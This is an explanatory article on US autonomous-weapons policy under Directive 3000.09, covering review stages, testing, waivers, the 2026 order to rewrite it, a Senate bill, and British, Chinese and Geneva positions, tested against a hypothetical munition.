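Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group that includes Pentagon lawyers and testers supports these officials.

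In most programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, so engineers can build early prototypes without senior approval. Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments, and a prototype can count as fielded. American combat trials like Russia's around Zaporizhzhia would therefore seem to need the second approval, the one required before fielding.

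The Department of Defense lists seven things for the officials to verify at each stage. Most of them start as a plan or a design and have to become a result:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The weapon, its controls and its training have been shown to allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in the environment, data and use |
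| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Only the first list includes the requirement on time and area and the requirement that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, the officials have to rely on the tests and the legal review to show that the finished weapon meets both. The second list adds training, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

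The developers of the imaginary munition could first present a plan to test it against storm radars and decoys, then return some years later with the results. The directive does not specify what results would be good enough. It makes the research office responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so a pass mark may exist elsewhere. Without one, three officials could approve a munition that strikes the wrong object in one mission in 20, and their successors could reject one that does so in one in 1,000.

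Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Every correction weakens the earlier test evidence, so the Department of Defense requires more tests after a change to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. The department pays particular attention to the "state transition matrix", which describes how a weapon can move from one operating state to another. Suppose the munition could originally go from "searching" to "link lost" to "returning". If an update also let it go from "link lost" to "attacking", testers might have to repeat the operational tests of the whole weapon.

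In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality would still apply.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require manual control, so a commander could meet it by choosing the area, the time and the target profile for a munition that nobody then watches. News reports often wrongly describe the directive as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, or as a rule that a person must approve every shot.

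Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. The text supports only a weaker conclusion, that nobody may field such a weapon without the required approvals or a waiver. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has obtained either, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

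Congress is likely to know more about these weapons than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and must tell Congress about any waiver. Until the end of 2029, it must also report to Congress every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive includes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, the fifth of which, "governable", comes close to requiring an off switch. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A munition without a radio link could comply only if an onboard monitor detected the behaviour.

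### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The basic procedure dates from 2012, and the 2023 version kept most of it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original definition, in which an autonomous weapon needs no further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version omits the word "human", but this makes no practical difference because it defines an operator as a person.

The 2023 version created the working group and applied the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. It also widened the exemptions. In 2012, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only if it protected a staffed base or a crewed platform, but the newer text also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed platforms. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected AI to play a growing part in a range of systems, though not in every autonomous weapon.

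The 2012 directive required that, if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped this requirement. In principle the deletion changes little, since a weapon meant to choose new targets after losing its link is not semi-autonomous and would need the senior review. But designers have lost a specific fail-safe requirement for a very common failure. They now have a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, with "communications degradation" as one item in a long list of causes. The Pentagon's Precepts Guide still contains similar advice, but only as a recommendation.

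### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have updated the directive without publishing it, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

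In the memorandum, the White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which can conflict with its aim of making the AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Read strictly, this standard would be hard to meet for a munition that attacks out of contact, because nobody can monitor or correct it. Robustness includes keeping up some level of performance "outside intended operating conditions". For a weapon, the safest way to perform in those conditions is often to stop attacking. A designer could satisfy both the memorandum and the operational envelope by making a munition that was never tested in snow recognise it and fly home.

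Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the speed of the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes his letter of 12 June, in which he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in host countries. Gallego (2026) added that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights after such an incident, which would give enemies a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. This is a good argument for testing against deception, even on purely military grounds. A 90-day deadline is weaker evidence of danger, because officials can clarify a definition in that time without touching any safeguard.

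### Does software that directs weapons count as a weapon?

The rewrite reopened an argument about what the directive should cover. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor reports, assigns targets and decides when to strike can select and engage targets in the directive's sense, whatever weapon it uses. CSIS wants to define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

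Suppose a program watches 40 drones, chooses 40 trucks and sends one drone to each. Each drone attacks only its assigned truck, so on its own it looks semi-autonomous. But the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the trucks, so the program and the drones together seem to be an autonomous weapon under the current text. The CSIS proposal would make this explicit and require the program to be reviewed before anyone connected it to a particular drone. That would improve safety, because one fault in the program could misdirect all 40 drones.

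The proposal's weakness is a broader sentence in which CSIS would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could cover a program that decides which fuel lorry to send to an airfield. Three busy Pentagon officials could not review every such program twice.

Tan favours clarifying the existing terms. In one example, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If a drone finds a tank in that area, there is no way to tell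 whether it belonged to the original group, so the drone's task has become much more like an attack on any tank of that model.

Tan also asks how the directive classifies AI agents that only propose courses of action to a commander. The software is an adviser if the commander examines each proposal, but it effectively chooses the targets if the commander accepts all of them in seconds. A definition based on design would classify the software the same way in both cases.

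The word "intended" in the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon creates a related problem. Tan describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If only procedure keeps a drone semi-autonomous, a unit under pressure could make it autonomous by changing a setting. The directive forbids this without approval, but a designer could prevent it by leaving the autonomous mode out of the software.

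Officials could adopt both proposals by extending the directive to software that sends weapons to targets, as CSIS wants, and stating how far a target group may scatter before an operator has to select it again.

### What Congress may add

Congress could make parts of the directive law, so that a future defence secretary could not simply delete them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the existing review procedure into law and add requirements for the weapons themselves:

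- human operators can supervise the system
- there is a way to intervene or end its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data
- the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets

This goes further than the directive. Under a strict reading, the imaginary munition could not search without a link, since nobody could supervise it. A more lenient reading might accept a timer or a boundary monitor as a way to end its operation. The fail-safe clause is the oddest of the five, because manual control helps when the software malfunctions and the link works, but not when the link has failed. A designer then needs a safe state that the weapon can reach on its own.

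The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be its most useful provision for safety, because there are hardly any public figures on how often these weapons attack the wrong object. Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than accidents, and investigators can learn the same lesson from them, for example when an operator stops a drone from attacking a bus.

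The committee gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Liang notes that the same year's budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House version of the bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The House passed it on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), but the bill had not become law by early December.

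Congress's interest comes partly from a dispute over who may restrict the use of a company's AI model. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that President Trump ordered agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

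In practice, supervision depends on who can switch the software off. Under NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier able to shut down a model during a battle might leave a ship undefended, and a hacker might gain the same ability. But the supplier may also be the first to learn that a model has a dangerous fault. The rule still lets a supplier report the fault and offer a correction, provided the government decides whether to install it.

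### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the American forces' adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command by linking troops with companies so they can adapt quickly and repeatedly, and by moving decisions and money closer to the front line.

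*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memorandum from the project's leaders, who plan to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs legislation, but the leaders wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act.

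The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to keep adapting them, which could strain the review procedure. A unit that updated its drones' target-recognition software every two weeks would produce 26 versions a year, and any update that went beyond what officials had approved would need both reviews again.

Under the directive, officials could avoid this by approving a range in advance, such as six models of radar and a list of expected decoys. Engineers could then update the software within that range, as long as they repeated the tests. This would work badly if officials made the range so wide that almost nothing fell outside it, or if they relied on urgent-need waivers whenever the reviews took too long.

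### Britain and China on supervision and termination

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or controlling it by setting its operating limits. JSP 936, a 2024 British defence directive on dependable AI, turns the policy's ethical principles into duties for the people who develop and use the technology.

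Britain therefore accepts the disputed view that setting limits can amount to control. Under its policy, a commander might exercise enough control by confining the munition to a small area and a short time. The policy sets no figures for either, so its effect depends on what officials accept as appropriate.

In a 2022 working paper for the expert group in Geneva, China said it would distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics: it is lethal, it acts without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn by itself in ways beyond human expectations.

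Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics. If the category requires all five, a designer could avoid it by adding a stop button, freezing the software before launch or giving the weapon a target list. Being able to terminate a weapon is also different from supervising it. A drone that obeys a recall signal can be terminated even if nobody is watching it, but its owner may not know when to send the signal.

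China's description of an acceptable weapon is much stricter, since people must always keep control and be able to suspend it at any time. The hypothetical munition without a link fits neither category. It is not unacceptable, because it has a target profile, does not learn in flight and stops searching after 90 minutes, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The working paper is a negotiating position, not an instruction to Chinese forces comparable to Directive 3000.09.

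### What the Geneva talks have agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. One of the convention's protocols contains the 1996 limits on mines that fail to self-destruct, so states have used this forum before to agree on numbers that an engineer could test.

The rules on autonomous weapons are far less specific. In 2019, the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The principles most relevant to safety are:

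- The law of war applies fully to these weapons.
- People remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- Human involvement may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life.
- States should assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment.
- They should consider physical security and protection against hacking and spoofing.

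A designer could satisfy the principle on risk by writing a risk assessment, even if the assessment showed a high risk. The principles set no limit on how much risk may remain after precautions are taken. They also do not require a person to watch a weapon or be able to stop it.

In 2023, the expert group went a little further and agreed that states should train a weapon's users and, when necessary, limit the types of target it can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These are most of the limits in an operational envelope, but "when necessary" lets each state decide when they apply.

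The group has since worked on a draft agreement that uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Drafts in 2025 also mentioned self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms as ways to limit a weapon's operation. States dropped the restriction to targets that are military by nature, so the draft would no longer rule out a target profile for ordinary lorries that soldiers had borrowed.

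### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and left open whether this would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

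The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. It had already promoted a political declaration on military AI, which the Congressional Research Service says 58 states had endorsed by late November 2024. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated target identification could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, benefits that a broad ban might prevent. Russia raised procedural objections at the conference and argued that the law of war already governs the technology.

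Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiating is a modest commitment, and many of the 98 states do not want a complete ban. The Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 countries that do.

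The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it delayed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

All sides in this dispute accept that the law of war applies, but they disagree about whether it is specific enough. Existing law requires an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but a designer cannot learn from it whether a munition may search for 20 minutes or 20 hours. Supporters of a treaty want states to settle such questions together. Opponents can reply that the right answer differs between a desert and a town, and that a fixed limit might rule out a weapon that would have spared civilians. These are mainly objections to a single number for all situations, and a treaty can vary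 its rules by situation, as the mine protocol does for mines inside and outside fenced areas.

Legal force matters partly because national rules are easy to change. The United States already has more detailed requirements than the Geneva drafts, but a president was able to order the US requirements rewritten in 90 days. A treaty would be harder to weaken, though it would bind only the states that joined. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention without Russian or American consent, as states did for cluster munitions. That treaty would probably be stricter, but it might not bind some of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

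### What each text would require of a designer

The imaginary munition is a useful test case because its designer must decide whether it may search for and attack targets without a radio link. Some of the answers below are inferences, since none of the texts mentions a weapon quite like this one.

| Text | Force | What the designer has to provide | Search without a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon, but the senior review can be waived | Limits on time and area, clear controls, evidence from tests | Yes, after two approvals |
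| Senate committee's bill | None until it becomes law | Supervision, a way to stop, records of target selection | Doubtful |
| British policy | Internal policy | Human involvement, possibly through operating limits | Possibly |
| China's criteria | Negotiating position | A way to terminate it, or the absence of another of the five characteristics | Not "unacceptable", but not clearly acceptable |
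| Geneva principles and conclusions | Not binding | Risk assessment, security, and limits on target, time, area and scale when necessary | Yes, if its use would be lawful |
| ICRC's proposals | Recommendation to states | Tight limits, supervision and an off switch that works in time | No |

A clock, a boundary monitor and a record of why the software chose each target would help a munition meet the requirements in several of these texts. None of them is hard to build, though the record has to survive the explosion or be sent by radio beforehand. A communications link that works under jamming is much harder to build. The designer could instead include a setting that makes the munition return home whenever it loses contact, and let each army decide whether to use it. In the United States, the munition would still need both approvals, because one of its modes would be autonomous.
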